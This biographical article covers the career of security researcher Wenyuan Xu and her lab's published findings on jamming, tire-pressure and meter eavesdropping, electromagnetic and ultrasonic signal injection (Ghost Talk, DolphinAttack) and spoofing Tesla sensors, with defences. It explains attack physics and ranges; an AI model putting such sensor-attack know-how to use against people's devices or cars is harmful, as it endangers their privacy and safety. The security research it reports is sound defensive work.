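# Wenyuan Xu: career and research, from wireless security at Rutgers to Zhejiang University's USSLab

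## Who is Wenyuan Xu, and how did her career run?

Wenyuan Xu (徐文渊) is a Chinese computer scientist and a professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where she directs the Ubiquitous System Security Lab (USSLab). She studies the security of devices that measure the physical world and act on those measurements, such as cars, phones, smart speakers and power equipment. She is known for showing that an attacker can often exploit a device by feeding false signals to its sensors, without altering its software. DolphinAttack (2017) used ultrasound, which people cannot hear, to give commands to voice assistants, and it brought her lab coverage in the general press. The lab has also fed false signals to the sensors of a Tesla car, and has since studied the AI models that interpret sensor data.

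Xu earned her first two degrees at Zhejiang University, where she now teaches. The fullest dated account of her education is *Wenyuan Xu, Zhejiang University*, a speaker biography from a 2018 security conference, published by USENIX, an American association for computing research. It lists a B.S. in electrical engineering with highest honours in 1998, an M.S. in computer science and engineering in 2001, and a Ph.D. in electrical and computer engineering from Rutgers University in New Jersey in 2007. Wade Trappe and Yanyong Zhang jointly supervised her doctorate, which was on defence against jamming, the sending of radio interference to stop others from communicating. Both later wrote the book *Securing Emerging Wireless Systems* (2009) with her and Yingying Chen.

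After Rutgers, she joined the computer science and engineering faculty at the University of South Carolina. Her biographies mention only the rank she reached there, associate professor. She almost certainly started as an assistant professor, because in 2009 she won a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which is reserved for faculty without tenure. At South Carolina she also worked on a study of the radio sensors that report tire pressure in cars. In 2012 she won a place in China's Young Thousand Talents programme, a government scheme for recruiting early-career scientists from abroad, and in 2013 she returned to Zhejiang as a professor.

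The move was less abrupt than those dates suggest. An undated biography on InfoconDB, a database of conference talks, lists her as both a professor at Zhejiang and an associate professor at South Carolina. She most likely kept her South Carolina affiliation for a while after joining Zhejiang. Two of her joint papers with Song Wang, a computer vision researcher at South Carolina, date from 2017. By 2018, USENIX was describing her South Carolina post in the past tense. These sources don't establish when that post ended, and the undated biography is not evidence that she holds both posts today.

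Xu's own page lists her as a professor in the Department of System Science and Engineering, in the College of Electrical Engineering. It lists no deanship, company role or government post. But its newest papers date from 2021, so it is weak evidence of her positions in 2025 or 2026. She was still active in 2025, when she co-authored a paper at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and one of her doctoral students defended a thesis.

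### USSLab and Xiaoyu Ji

USSLab is part of the College of Electrical Engineering, on the university's Yuquan campus in Hangzhou. This is slightly unusual, since most security groups belong to computer science departments, but it suits Xu, who has moved between the two disciplines since her master's degree. The lab says it works on security in general, with a main focus on embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) and the internet of things (everyday objects with a network connection). Xu describes her own interest as "diving into the analog world", which means studying the electrical signals inside a device as well as its code.

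USSLab is best known for its research on attacks, but it has other projects too. iCare recognises whether a phone's user is a child from the way they touch it. FBSleuth identifies an illegal mobile-phone base station from the marks that small manufacturing flaws leave on its radio signal, and is intended as a forensic tool to help convict the people who run such stations.

It is unclear how many people work at the lab. USSLab's *Members* lists eight former undergraduates who continued their studies outside mainland China, most of whom left Zhejiang between 2018 and 2021. Three went to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and the others went to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Northwestern, Michigan, the University of Southern California and ETH Zurich. Some had already published with Xu. For example, Qi Pang and Lixu Wang co-wrote a 2021 paper on tracing photographs of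 a screen by their moiré patterns, and Yan Long, who went to Michigan, had worked on a method for detecting faked voices.

Two of the doctoral graduates have done particularly well. Chen Yan won a 2021 dissertation award from the Chinese council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which goes to at most two people a year, according to USSLab. Yan has since lectured on sensor security under the lab's name. Yushi Cheng finished in 2021, won one of 400 places in a national postdoctoral scheme and went to Tsinghua University. Cheng returned to Zhejiang in December 2023 as an assistant professor at the ZJU-UIUC Institute, run jointly with the University of Illinois, according to the institute's *Yushi CHENG* profile. Cheng's recent interests include the security of generative AI models.

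Accounts of the lab differ on whether Xu leads it alone. She is usually called its director, although her own page mentions the lab without listing a title for her there. There is a fairly good case for calling Xiaoyu Ji, also a professor at Zhejiang, her co-leader in research. When the university put DolphinAttack among its ten main academic advances of 2017, USSLab described the project as "led by Xu Wenyuan and Ji Xiaoyu". Jiang, the student who defended in May 2025, names both as supervisors and lists four patents on which both are inventors. Ji is also an author of eleven of the twelve conference papers that Xu lists for 2018 to 2021. On two of them, his name has an asterisk, which usually marks the corresponding author.

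So they run projects and train students together, but that doesn't mean the university has appointed two directors, and no source reports that it has.

### Honours

Xu's honours recognise different things. She won an NSF CAREER award in 2009, two years after her doctorate. The NSF gives these research grants to junior faculty based on a plan that combines research and teaching, so the award reflected the promise of her future work. Tesla named her to its security researcher hall of fame in 2014 and 2016. The company uses the list to thank outsiders who report security flaws, so an entry means that it took a report seriously, not that it judged the science.

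The best-paper awards are a better guide to that, because other researchers in the field choose them. DolphinAttack won one in 2017 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), one of the four leading conferences in computer security. DeWiCam won another in 2018 at AsiaCCS, the smaller Asian sister conference. USSLab gives the odds as 5 in 115 and 3 in 60. These are apparently the number of winning papers out of the number in contention, which would mean that a few other teams also won each year. DeWiCam is a defensive tool that uses an ordinary smartphone to find hidden wireless cameras. It doesn't need to decrypt anything, because streaming video produces a recognisable pattern of traffic even when it is encrypted. In tests on 20 cameras, it detected them with 99% accuracy within 2.7 seconds. Ultracomm won a third best-paper award in 2019 at QShine, a smaller conference.

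In 2019 she served on the programme committees of all four leading security conferences, another sign of her standing among her peers. Committee members do the unpaid, laborious work of reading submissions and deciding which to accept, and organisers tend to ask people whose judgement they trust.

In April 2023 Xu was one of 20 individual winners of the Chinese Young Women in Science Award. The All-China Women's Federation, the China Association for Science and Technology, China's UNESCO commission and L'Oréal China founded the awards in 2004 to recognise young women who have made important discoveries. Zhejiang University (2023) credited her with more than 120 papers and two books, and with discovering and demonstrating attacks that use sound, light, electricity or magnetic fields to corrupt sensor measurements. The university also called her team's toolkit for finding weaknesses in connected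 sensors the "first" of its kind, and said it had improved the security of power-grid terminals, self-driving vehicles and smartphones. The announcement doesn't compare the toolkit with others, so readers can't use it to check whether the toolkit was first. Xu's biography on InfoconDB more cautiously places her "among the first" to find vulnerabilities in tire-pressure monitors and in automatic meter reading. Speakers usually supply their own conference biographies, so this too is probably close to self-description.

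At the end of the same year, Xu received her most senior honour. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body in her field, made her a Fellow in its class of 2024 "for contributions to embedded systems for automobile security" (IEEE Computer Society, 2023). The grade recognises exceptional distinction in engineering, and the IEEE's board gave it to 323 people that year, including Yongdae Kim, with whom Xu had written a 2020 paper on how to formalise sensor security. Her citation covers the work on cars, which she began in South Carolina, but not her work on voice assistants, which is better known outside the field.

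### Threat models and the path from signal to number

Security researchers begin by stating a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows, and can touch or reach. A finding means little without one. USSLab has produced false touches on phone screens in two ways. In WIGHT, the attacker controls the power that reaches the phone through its charging cable but has no access to the cable's data line. In GhostTouch, the attacker needs no cable, only an antenna within 40 millimetres of the screen. A traveller who never uses a public charging point is therefore safe from WIGHT but not from GhostTouch. Much of the disagreement about how worrying such work is comes from these assumptions, and hardly any of it from the physics. The older threat models of wireless security mostly concern spoofing, which means sending a false message or signal that a system accepts as real, such as a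 forged radio report of a flat tire. Cryptography works well against forged messages because a receiver can check who sent them, but it is much less useful when the sensor itself has measured the wrong thing, since the false reading then travels in a genuine message.

Yan (2025), in *Analog Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes how a device usually takes a measurement. A transducer turns a physical quantity such as sound or pressure into a small voltage, an amplifier enlarges it, and a filter removes unwanted frequencies. An analog-to-digital converter then samples the voltage at regular intervals and records each sample as a number. If a pressure sensor produces 2 millivolts and the amplifier multiplies this by 100, a converter that divides the range from 0 to 1 volt into 1,024 steps will report about 205. If an attacker can induce another 2 millivolts in the wire before the amplifier,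 the converter will report about 410, and the software, which receives only the number, will register a doubling of the pressure. Each component also has its own weaknesses. A converter that takes 1,000 samples a second cannot distinguish a vibration of 1,010 cycles per second from one of 10, because the two produce identical samples. The filter is meant to remove the faster one, but real filters only weaken unwanted signals. A signal injection attack, or transduction attack, uses sound, light, electromagnetic waves or some other physical signal to make a sensor report something false in this way. By Yan's count a smartphone has more than 14 sensors and a car between 60 and 100, and in most of them the software accepts whatever number it receives.

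## What did she find in her American years?

At Rutgers, Xu studied the jamming of radio links. At South Carolina, she turned to the wireless transmitters in car tires and household meters. Finally, with a group that included Kevin Fu of the University of Michigan, she studied how electrical interference affects the sensors in heart devices and microphones.

### Jamming, and how a radio can recognise it

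Xu did her thesis research on jamming at WINLAB, the wireless research laboratory at Rutgers. Encryption is little use against a jammer, who doesn't need to read or forge messages. Radio techniques that resist jamming existed, but most cheap commercial devices lacked them. So Xu and her supervisors asked whether an ordinary device could at least tell that someone was jamming it.

This is fairly hard, partly because jammers behave in different ways. For *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks* (2005), Xu, Trappe, Zhang and Timothy Wood built four kinds of jammer from small sensor radios called MICA2 Motes. A constant jammer sends random bits without pause. A deceptive jammer sends an unbroken stream of ordinary-looking packets, so that nearby radios stay in receiving mode and never transmit. A random jammer alternates between jamming and sleeping, which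 saves its battery. A reactive jammer stays quiet until it detects a transmission, then corrupts it.

The team put a sender and a receiver 30 inches apart, with the jammer equally far from both. They then measured how many of its packets the sender managed to send, and how many of those arrived intact. With the jammer 38.6 inches away, and radios that used a fixed threshold to decide whether the channel was busy, they got these results:

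| Jammer | Packets sent | Sent packets that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 2% |
| Deceptive | 0% | 0% |
| Random (equal jamming and sleeping time on average) | 70% | 17% |
| Reactive | 100% | 0% |

The constant jammer works here mainly by keeping the sender waiting, since these radios listen first and transmit only when the channel seems idle. A radio that adjusts its threshold to the background noise can still transmit. In the same position, it sent 74% of its packets, but fewer than 1% of them arrived. The reactive jammer is harder to notice from the sending end, where everything looks normal. But its reach was short, and at 54 inches more than 99% of packets got through. All the radios transmitted at the same low power, so a stronger jammer would reach further.

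No single measurement detected all four types of jammer. A constant jammer produced about the same average signal strength as a legitimate radio sending as fast as it could. The shape of the signal over time distinguished constant and deceptive jammers from normal traffic, but not random or reactive ones. Measuring how long a sender waited for a free channel also failed to detect random and reactive jammers.

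The delivery ratio, or share of packets that arrive, was better at distinguishing jamming from congestion. When Xu and colleagues congested the network with three senders at full speed, about 78% of packets still got through, whereas an effective jammer pushed the figure close to zero. But the ratio also falls close to zero when a neighbouring device's battery dies, so it can't confirm jamming on its own.

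Their solution was to check whether delivery ratio and signal strength are consistent. During a quiet period, a device records how strong the signal usually is at each level of delivery. Later, if delivery is poor even from its best neighbour, the device samples the signal strength. Innocent explanations, such as neighbours that have failed or moved away, fit a weak signal but not a strong one.

For example, suppose a sensor should receive 20 packets a second from its nearest neighbour, but only 10 of the 200 due over ten seconds arrive intact. If the neighbour had moved out of range, the sensor would pick up little more than background noise. Instead, it measures a signal as strong as the one that normally comes with near-perfect delivery, so it reports jamming. In the team's experiment, a reading counted as suspicious if delivery was below 65% and the signal was stronger than the normal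 range for that level of delivery. The readings for all four jammers met both conditions.

A second version of the check uses distance instead of signal strength, because a device should receive a close neighbour's transmissions clearly. Both versions need neighbours that send a minimum amount of traffic and an interference-free period to establish what is normal.

A device that detects jamming can try to escape it. Xu had already proposed "channel surfing", in which radios move to another channel once an attack begins, so they don't have to change channels constantly when there is no attack. But all the communicating devices must make the same move, and they can't reach each other until they have. A jammer can also scan for the new channel and follow them. Later researchers pointed out that the early work on channel surfing had addressed neither the overhead of coordinating the move nor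 jammers that scan. Her other suggestion, the "spatial retreat", has devices physically move away from the jammer, which doesn't work for sensors that can't move.

### Tire-pressure sensors

At South Carolina, Xu moved from studying blocked messages to studying forged ones. The United States required tire-pressure monitors in all new cars after 2008, following a scandal over failures of Firestone tires on Ford vehicles. A battery-powered sensor inside each tire measures the pressure and reports it by radio, because it's difficult to run a wire to a spinning wheel. Manufacturers had some reason to think these radio signals were harmless, since they were weak, the car's metal body might block them, and few people care about a stranger's tire pressure.

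Rouf, Miller and colleagues (2010), a team from South Carolina and Rutgers that included Xu and Trappe, tested that assumption in *Security and Privacy Vulnerabilities of In-Car Wireless Networks*. They chose two sensor systems common in American cars, without naming the makers, and worked out the message formats by warming, cooling and re-pressurising the sensors to see which bits changed. An engineer with a doctorate and experience of such work needed a few days to build a first system, while a master's student without that experience needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. The equipment cost $1,500.

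Neither system used encryption. Each message carried a 28- or 32-bit identifier that stayed the same for the sensor's life. Even 28 bits allow about 268 million values, slightly more than the number of passenger vehicles then registered in the country, and every car has four sensors. The team calculated that there would have to be more than a quadrillion cars before the chance of any two sharing the same four identifiers reached 1%.

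So the identifiers are good enough for tracking if someone can receive them. The team could read a sensor from 10.7 metres with a simple antenna, both in a hallway and from a car outdoors. Adding a cheap amplifier raised this to 40 metres. They describe that as the range "from a passing vehicle", but it is based on measurements from the indoor test. It's probably about right for the road too, since the car's body had made little difference without the amplifier. Vaszary, Slovacek and colleagues, in *Securing Tire Pressure Monitoring System for Vehicular Privacy*, also tracked sensor identifiers at up to 40 metres with low-cost equipment.

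A better objection is that the sensors transmit only about once a minute, in which time a car at 60 km/h covers a kilometre. To be certain of catching one message, an eavesdropper would need 110 receivers in a row, each covering 9.1 metres of road, which Rouf and colleagues admitted was too expensive. But an eavesdropper can also use the radio signal with which mechanics make the sensors transmit on demand. Using a mechanic's tool that reached only half a metre, the team got the identifier from a car moving at 35 km/h. Parked cars are easier, since both systems kept transmitting when the car was stationary.

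Research published in 2026 makes the tracking risk look more serious. For *Can't Hide Your Stride* (2026), Lizarribar, Scalingi and colleagues left receivers beside roads for ten weeks and picked up signals from at least 20,000 cars. The messages were still unencrypted and still carried fixed identifiers. The whole network had five receivers, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Uncover Method to Track Cars via Tire Sensors*. In *Every Car Made After 2008 Has the Same Digital Security Risk*, Edelstein (2026) reported that the receivers captured about six million signals and could pick them up from more than 160 feet (49 metres) away, even when the receivers were inside buildings. Fierce Sensors noted that each receiver cost about $100, compared with $1,500 for the 2010 equipment.

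The 20,000 figure is the number of cars the researchers overheard, but their study of what the signals reveal uses data from 12 cars whose identity they had verified. Lizarribar and colleagues found that they could infer from such signals when a driver was around, how the driver drove, and the type and weight of the vehicle. Learning a commuter's habits largely avoids the problem of the 110 receivers, because the commuter makes the trip regularly and an eavesdropper doesn't have to catch the car on any particular day.

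The evidence for the separate safety risk is still mainly from 2010. Rouf and colleagues sent forged messages to a car owned by one of them. The car checked that the identifier matched one of its own tires, but it could not check who had sent the message. When the team reported a pressure of zero, the dashboard immediately displayed zero. They could also turn on the low-pressure light with a message that reported normal pressure, as long as it contained a warning flag. In response to a forged message, the car requested a reading from the real sensor, received eight normal replies, and ignored them all.

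This worked from 38 metres away when the car was stationary, and between two of the researchers' own cars on a highway at 55 and 110 km/h. After two days of on-and-off experiments, the car's tire-pressure control unit stopped working. Restarting the car, driving it for hours and disconnecting the battery did not fix it, and a dealer had to replace the unit.

The team wrote that tire-pressure monitoring was "not yet a highly safety-critical system". A forged message can't deflate a tire or operate the brakes, but it can lead a driver to pull over in a place the attacker chooses. The team noted that robbers already did this by puncturing tires. Drivers could also learn to ignore real warnings after repeated false alarms.

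The two risks also need different fixes. Better software would stop many of the false warnings. The car could compare the reported pressure with the warning flag and detect when the real sensor contradicts a report, much like the consistency check for jamming. This wouldn't prevent tracking, so the team also recommended encrypting the whole message, including the identifier. They wanted each message to include a counter, so that an attacker couldn't replay an old one and successive messages would look unrelated. They also wanted a cryptographic code to prove that the message was genuine, and proposed protecting the wake-up signal so that strangers couldn't make the sensors transmit or run down their batteries.

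### Electricity meters

Xu's group next applied the same approach to the home, studying older utility meters that sent their readings by radio to passing utility trucks. More than 47 million of these meters, about a third of the national total, were already in use in the United States, while the smart meters that then worried privacy campaigners were still rare. Explaining why the team chose the older meters, Xu asked in *Is your utility meter getting personal?* (2012), "Are they secure? Will they leak private information?"

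*Neighborhood Watch* (Rouf, Mustafa and colleagues, 2012) studied electric meters that broadcast an unencrypted reading every 30 seconds, although the truck that collected the readings came only about once a month. With an amplifier, the team could receive the broadcasts from 300 metres away. From one apartment they picked up 485 meters, more than the 408 units in the complex.

In one test, 27 meters averaged less than 160 watt-hours per hour, which suggested that the apartments were empty. The team don't report checking this, and a frugal resident's meter could look the same. Their record of one neighbouring household is more persuasive. Two readings an hour were enough to show someone getting up at 7 on a Friday morning, leaving around 9 and returning at about 6 in the evening.

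The team also made a handheld reader display a fake meter number and reading. They tried the attack on a utility company's more advanced equipment too, but agreed with the company not to publish the results, so it isn't clear whether anyone could have falsified a real bill this way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Smart Grid Research Shows Last Generation Technologies Pose Privacy Risks* (2012) noted that newer smart meters should avoid the eavesdropping problem because they use encryption.

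Rouf and colleagues suggested protecting the old meters by placing a small jammer beside each one, an idea that drew on Xu's earlier work. The jammer would block every reading until an authorised truck signalled it to pause. In a trial with one meter and an eavesdropper about three metres away, it blocked every packet. Fitting millions of jammers would be a larger job, but probably cheaper than upgrading the meters.

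### Ghost Talk

Cryptography could have prevented most of the problems with tires and meters, but it would have done little against the attack in Xu's last major study from South Carolina. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used electromagnetic interference to change a sensor's measurement before the device turned it into data. Encrypting the link can't prevent this, and most of Xu's later work has also dealt with the security of measurements rather than messages.

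The attack works because any wire can act as an antenna. The digital parts of a device work at several volts, so a few stray millivolts rarely affect them. But a microphone or a heart sensor produces a signal of only about a millivolt, so interference can easily overwhelm that signal.

Against a device with a good filter, the attacker has to transmit at the same frequencies as the real signal, which takes a lot of power because short wires pick up low-frequency waves poorly. If the filter is poor or missing, the attacker can use a high-frequency radio wave that the wire picks up well, and the device's own amplifier will recover the signal from it. If the attacker wants a signal m(t) to appear, the wire should pick up (1 + m(t))·cos(2πft), where f is the high radio frequency. An ideal amplifier would only enlarge this voltage, but a real one also adds a small multiple, B, of its square. Squaring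 the wave produces a slow component, B·(1 + m(t))²/2, which contains B·m(t). The microphone circuit then removes the fast components, leaving m(t) with some distortion, much as an AM radio does.

The technique was quite effective against consumer electronics. With less than a tenth of a watt, the team injected sound into a Bluetooth headset and webcams from one to two metres away. The music-recognition service Shazam identified an injected song that had never been played aloud in the room. On a standard measure of speech clarity, which runs from 0 to 1, the injected signal scored 0.72, compared with 0.69 for sound played through a loudspeaker. The team also used injected touch tones to enter a card number and zip code on a bank's automated phone line.

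The results for the heart devices were much more reassuring, although these devices attracted more alarm. The team tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators, using about 10 watts. A pacemaker holds back its pulse when it detects a natural heartbeat, so a forged heartbeat can make it stop pacing. With the leads in open air, all four devices stopped pacing, at typical maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres. One of the defibrillators also delivered an unnecessary shock, at up to 1.67 metres.

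Because these devices are implanted in the body rather than used in open air, the team also submerged them and their leads in salt water, which conducts electricity rather like the body does. All four kept pacing. With only the tips of the leads in the water, the attack stopped both of the devices tested from pacing, but only within 5 centimetres. They also had a cardiologist implant one defibrillator in a synthetic human body with circulating fluid, where the attack worked up to 8 centimetres from the leads, though in only two trials. The abstract's figure of under 5 centimetres leaves out this result. An attacker with this equipment would practically have to touch the patient, and Foo Kune and colleagues concluded that they had not found "an urgent public health risk". They did not test a more powerful transmitter, which might reach further.

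The team's defences block the interfering signal or subtract it from the sensor's output. A conductive coating on a webcam, even with large holes for the lens and buttons, meant an attacker would need about 10,000 times more power for the same effect. A filter that blocked high frequencies did about as well. Medical devices already used both to some extent, but most of the consumer devices the team tested had no such protection. A device can also measure the interference around it with a spare antenna and subtract an estimate of it from the sensor's signal.

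The most inventive defence, for pacemakers, was a kind of consistency check that used the heart itself as the second source of evidence. For a short time after a beat, heart muscle can't contract again. When the pacemaker detects a beat, it can immediately send a small pulse. If the beat was real, the muscle won't respond. If the pacemaker then senses another beat, either the first one was forged or interference is still reaching the lead. In both cases it should ignore the sensor, and it can switch to pacing at a pre-set rate. The team tested the method only on a computer model of the heart, and said that it needed more medical research.

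## What has her lab shown about deceiving sensors?

In Ghost Talk, Xu and her co-authors used radio interference to change what a sensor measured. At Zhejiang, her lab tried similar attacks on products that millions of people own, first on the sensors that help cars avoid obstacles and then on the microphones in phones and smart speakers. The attacks worked on most of the products, though often only at close range.

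### The sensors of a Tesla

In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Xu and Liu tested ultrasonic sensors, radar and cameras. They used a Tesla Model S for most of the tests because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, relied on all three. Jianhao Liu worked at Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company. The team presented the work in August 2016 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

An ultrasonic parking sensor sends out a short pulse and times the echo. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so an echo that returns after 10 milliseconds has travelled 3.4 metres, and the obstacle is 1.7 metres away. The sensor uses only the first echo it receives, so if an attacker's pulse arrives after 5 milliseconds, the sensor reports an obstacle at 0.85 metres instead. Timing the fake pulse is difficult because the sensor accepts echoes for less than 12 milliseconds in every 100 or so,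 and cars vary the interval between pulses. The team made the Tesla display an obstacle where there was none, but most of the time the readings jumped at random.

Jamming was easier and more dangerous. When the team exposed eight stand-alone sensors to constant ultrasonic noise, some reported an obstacle right in front of them and others reported nothing. The second reaction occurs because the sensor raises its detection threshold in noisy surroundings so that noise doesn't register as an echo, but real echoes then fall below the threshold too. The cars the team tested, from Tesla, Audi, Volkswagen and Ford, all seemed to work this way. They stopped detecting a real obstacle and gave no warning.

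Jamming worked on the Tesla's parking display from 10 metres away. It also worked when the car was parking itself, or driving with nobody inside under a feature called Summon. The moving car ignored obstacles and hit them, but only when the jammer was within a metre of it. The team could also hide an obstacle or a person from the sensors with sound-absorbing foam.

The radar results are more limited because the car was stationary. It stood 2 to 3 metres from a cart of equipment, which the dashboard displayed as another car. When the team transmitted in the radar's frequency band, the displayed car disappeared, and it came back when they stopped. This happened every time, with Autopilot on or off. The team also saw the displayed distance change periodically while they adjusted a fake radar signal, but they found this effect partly by luck.

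In their bench tests, a bright LED or a laser pointed straight at the camera blinded it, and a laser at close range damaged it permanently. An infrared LED had no effect. According to Futurism's *Tesla Hacked*, blinding the cameras on the Tesla itself only switched Autopilot off and returned control to the driver.

The team reported their findings to Tesla in March 2016. In a reply published in Forbes' *Hackers Fool Tesla Autopilot Into Making Obstacles 'Disappear'* (2016), the company thanked them but said it couldn't reproduce "any real-world cases that pose risk to Tesla drivers". It didn't plan to update its cars. Xu agreed that real attacks were unlikely and would take "very highly motivated attackers, with budgets". She told Forbes that the radar equipment cost about three times as much as the car, which started at $70,000. The researchers said the radar attack could work from 20 metres,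 much further than in their paper. They hadn't tried it on a moving car, partly because Xu worried that the Tesla would speed up and destroy the equipment.

Tesla's reply is reasonable for the radar, but less so for the ultrasonic sensors. The ultrasonic equipment cost no more than $40, according to Futurism, and the team had used it to make a moving car hit things. The main limit is that an attacker would have to be within a metre of a car moving at parking speed. Craig Smith, an automotive security expert, told Forbes that a car should stop when its sensors give seriously conflicting readings. Xu had used much the same idea, a consistency check, against radio jamming.

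### DolphinAttack

The lab's most famous attack is on microphones. People can't hear ultrasound, which is sound above about 20,000 cycles per second (20 kHz), and a phone's microphone circuit has a filter that should remove it. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that a voice command carried on ultrasound can still reach a voice assistant, because the microphone converts part of it to audible frequencies before the signal reaches the filter.

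The physics is the same as in Ghost Talk, with ultrasound instead of radio waves: the circuit's output includes a small multiple of the square of its input. Suppose that the input, s, consists of two tones, at 25 kHz and 32 kHz, neither of which anyone can hear:

s = cos(2π·25,000t) + cos(2π·32,000t)

Squaring this gives the square of each tone plus twice their product. The two squares contain only a constant and tones at 50 and 64 kHz. The product is more interesting, because of a standard rule about cosines:

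2·cos(a)·cos(b) = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

So the product contains a tone at 32 − 25 = 7 kHz and another at 32 + 25 = 57 kHz. The filter removes everything above 20 kHz but leaves the 7 kHz tone, which the device records like any other sound.

To send speech, the attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone rise and fall with the voice, as with the radio wave in Ghost Talk. The team measured a distortion of 7.6 in the recovered copy of the word "Hey", compared with 3.1 when they played the word aloud, but speech recognition typically works when distortion is below 8.

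The team assumed that the attacker couldn't touch the device and that its owner wasn't using it. They tested 16 device models with seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. Silent commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and interfered with an Audi's navigation system. Zhang and colleagues wrote that all the devices interpreted the commands correctly, but in their results the iPhone 6 Plus responded to its wake phrase from 2 centimetres away and then failed to recognise the command.

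The range depended heavily on the microphone hardware, as these examples show:

| Device | Maximum distance for a command | Maximum distance for the wake phrase |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

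Only the first three of these, out of all 16 devices, accepted commands from more than a metre away. The median range for the 15 that accepted any commands was 31 centimetres.

Other evidence suggests that these distances were far from the maximum. Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal at Princeton independently found the same weakness, and in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) they reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. The DolphinAttack team later reached 19.8 metres with an array of transmitters, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). But an attacker can't keep increasing the power, because air and loudspeakers also distort strong ultrasound, which eventually makes the command audible.

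Background noise also limits the attack. In a quiet office, an Apple Watch recognised both "Hey Siri" and "Turn on airplane mode" every time. With recorded street noise playing, it recognised "Hey Siri" 90% of the time, but the longer command only 30%.

Speaker recognition also gives some protection. Siri was supposed to respond to "Hey Siri" only in its owner's voice, though it didn't check who spoke the command that followed. The team trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others. All 89 could give it a command once it was awake, but only 35 (39%) could wake it. The team also woke it by joining pieces of other words in the voice it had learned. Because that voice was synthetic too, these tests don't show how easily an attacker could have impersonated a real person. The Echo lacked this protection and responded to anyone who said "Alexa".

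### How good are the defences?

Zhang and colleagues proposed two changes to the hardware but tested neither. Manufacturers could use microphones that don't respond to ultrasound, and the team thought the iPhone 6 Plus already came close. Or they could add a circuit that detects a command on an ultrasonic carrier and subtracts it from the recording.

They tested a software defence. Commands that have passed through this process differ slightly from normal speech, mainly between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and a simple machine-learning classifier can learn the difference. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly. This is very little evidence, since every recording was of "Hey Siri" and the voices came from only two speech-synthesis programs. The lab later pointed out that a skilled attacker can remove such traces.

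*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compares the volume at a smart speaker's different microphones, which is harder to fake. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of 68 centimetres, so it bends easily around a speaker 10 centimetres wide and reaches all its microphones at about the same volume. Ultrasound at 25 kHz has a wavelength of only 1.4 centimetres, so the speaker's body blocks much of it and the microphones on the far side receive a much weaker signal. EarArray therefore treats a large difference in volume as a sign of an attack.

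EarArray distinguished silent commands from spoken ones with 99% accuracy, and worked about equally well at distances from 30 centimetres to 3 metres. It could also identify the rough direction of an attack, with at least 97.89% accuracy in each of four directions. But the team had to build their own microphone arrays, because commercial devices didn't let them record each microphone separately. Their model of a smart speaker had four of its five microphones around the side, whereas all five commercial speakers they listed had theirs on top. The differences in volume between microphones would probably be smaller with that layout, so it isn't clear that EarArray would work as well on a speaker people already own.

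Independent work suggests that manufacturers haven't fixed the underlying weakness. In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025), Ning, He and colleagues at Northwest University in Xi'an tested 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. Using equipment that fits in a travel bag, they sent silent commands that succeeded 76% of the time on average at 8.85 metres. The iPhone 14 Pro was the most vulnerable, with a 90% success rate at 9.2 metres. When volunteers walked briskly with a phone in their pocket, the average range fell to 4.1 metres. The team assumed that the attacker could first clone the owner's voice from a few recordings.

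People could also cover a device with a material that blocks ultrasound, but *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that traditional filters need more than 13 units to block a broad range of attack signals, making them too bulky for a portable device. Better microphones would fix the problem at its source but would not protect devices already in use.

### The sounds in Cuba

Xu also used the physics of DolphinAttack to offer an explanation for strange high-pitched sounds heard by American diplomats in Cuba. The diplomats had reported hearing loss and other injuries after hearing the sounds, and the Associated Press (AP) published recordings in October 2017. In *On Cuba, Diplomats, Ultrasound, and Intermodulation Distortion*, Yan, Fu and Xu (2018) investigated whether ultrasound could have produced the recorded sounds. Xu was then a visiting scholar at the University of Michigan, and Fu described the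 work to Michigan Public (2018) as a "side project".

The AP recording contained a cluster of tones around 7 kHz, about 180 Hz apart. A 25 kHz tone and a 32 kHz tone would account for the 7 kHz, which is the difference between them. If the 32 kHz tone also varies in strength 180 times a second, it produces two weaker tones, at 31.82 and 32.18 kHz. Subtracting 25 from each gives 6.82 and 7.18 kHz, which matches the spacing in the recording. The team tried this in the laboratory and heard a high-pitched sound where the two beams crossed. It disappeared when they turned one of them off. They didn't need a microphone to produce the sound, because air can mix strong ultrasonic tones as a microphone does.

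They suggested that the sound might have been accidental. For example, an eavesdropping device that sent its recordings by ultrasound could have interfered with a second source, such as a pest repeller or a room-occupancy sensor.

Their report showed only that ultrasound could make a sound like the one in the recording. They assumed there had been ultrasound in Havana and worked backwards. Their evidence was also poor, since an AP video showed one phone recording another. They didn't test whether ultrasound could get through walls, how far it would carry, or whether the audible sound could injure anyone, and they had no new evidence about the injuries. They stated all of this in the report and said they had not ruled out other causes.

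In 2019 the biologists Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Zapata offered a simpler explanation for the recording by matching it to the call of a Caribbean cricket. That leaves little reason to think the recording came from ultrasound, though it doesn't settle what made the diplomats ill.

### A general account of sensor attacks

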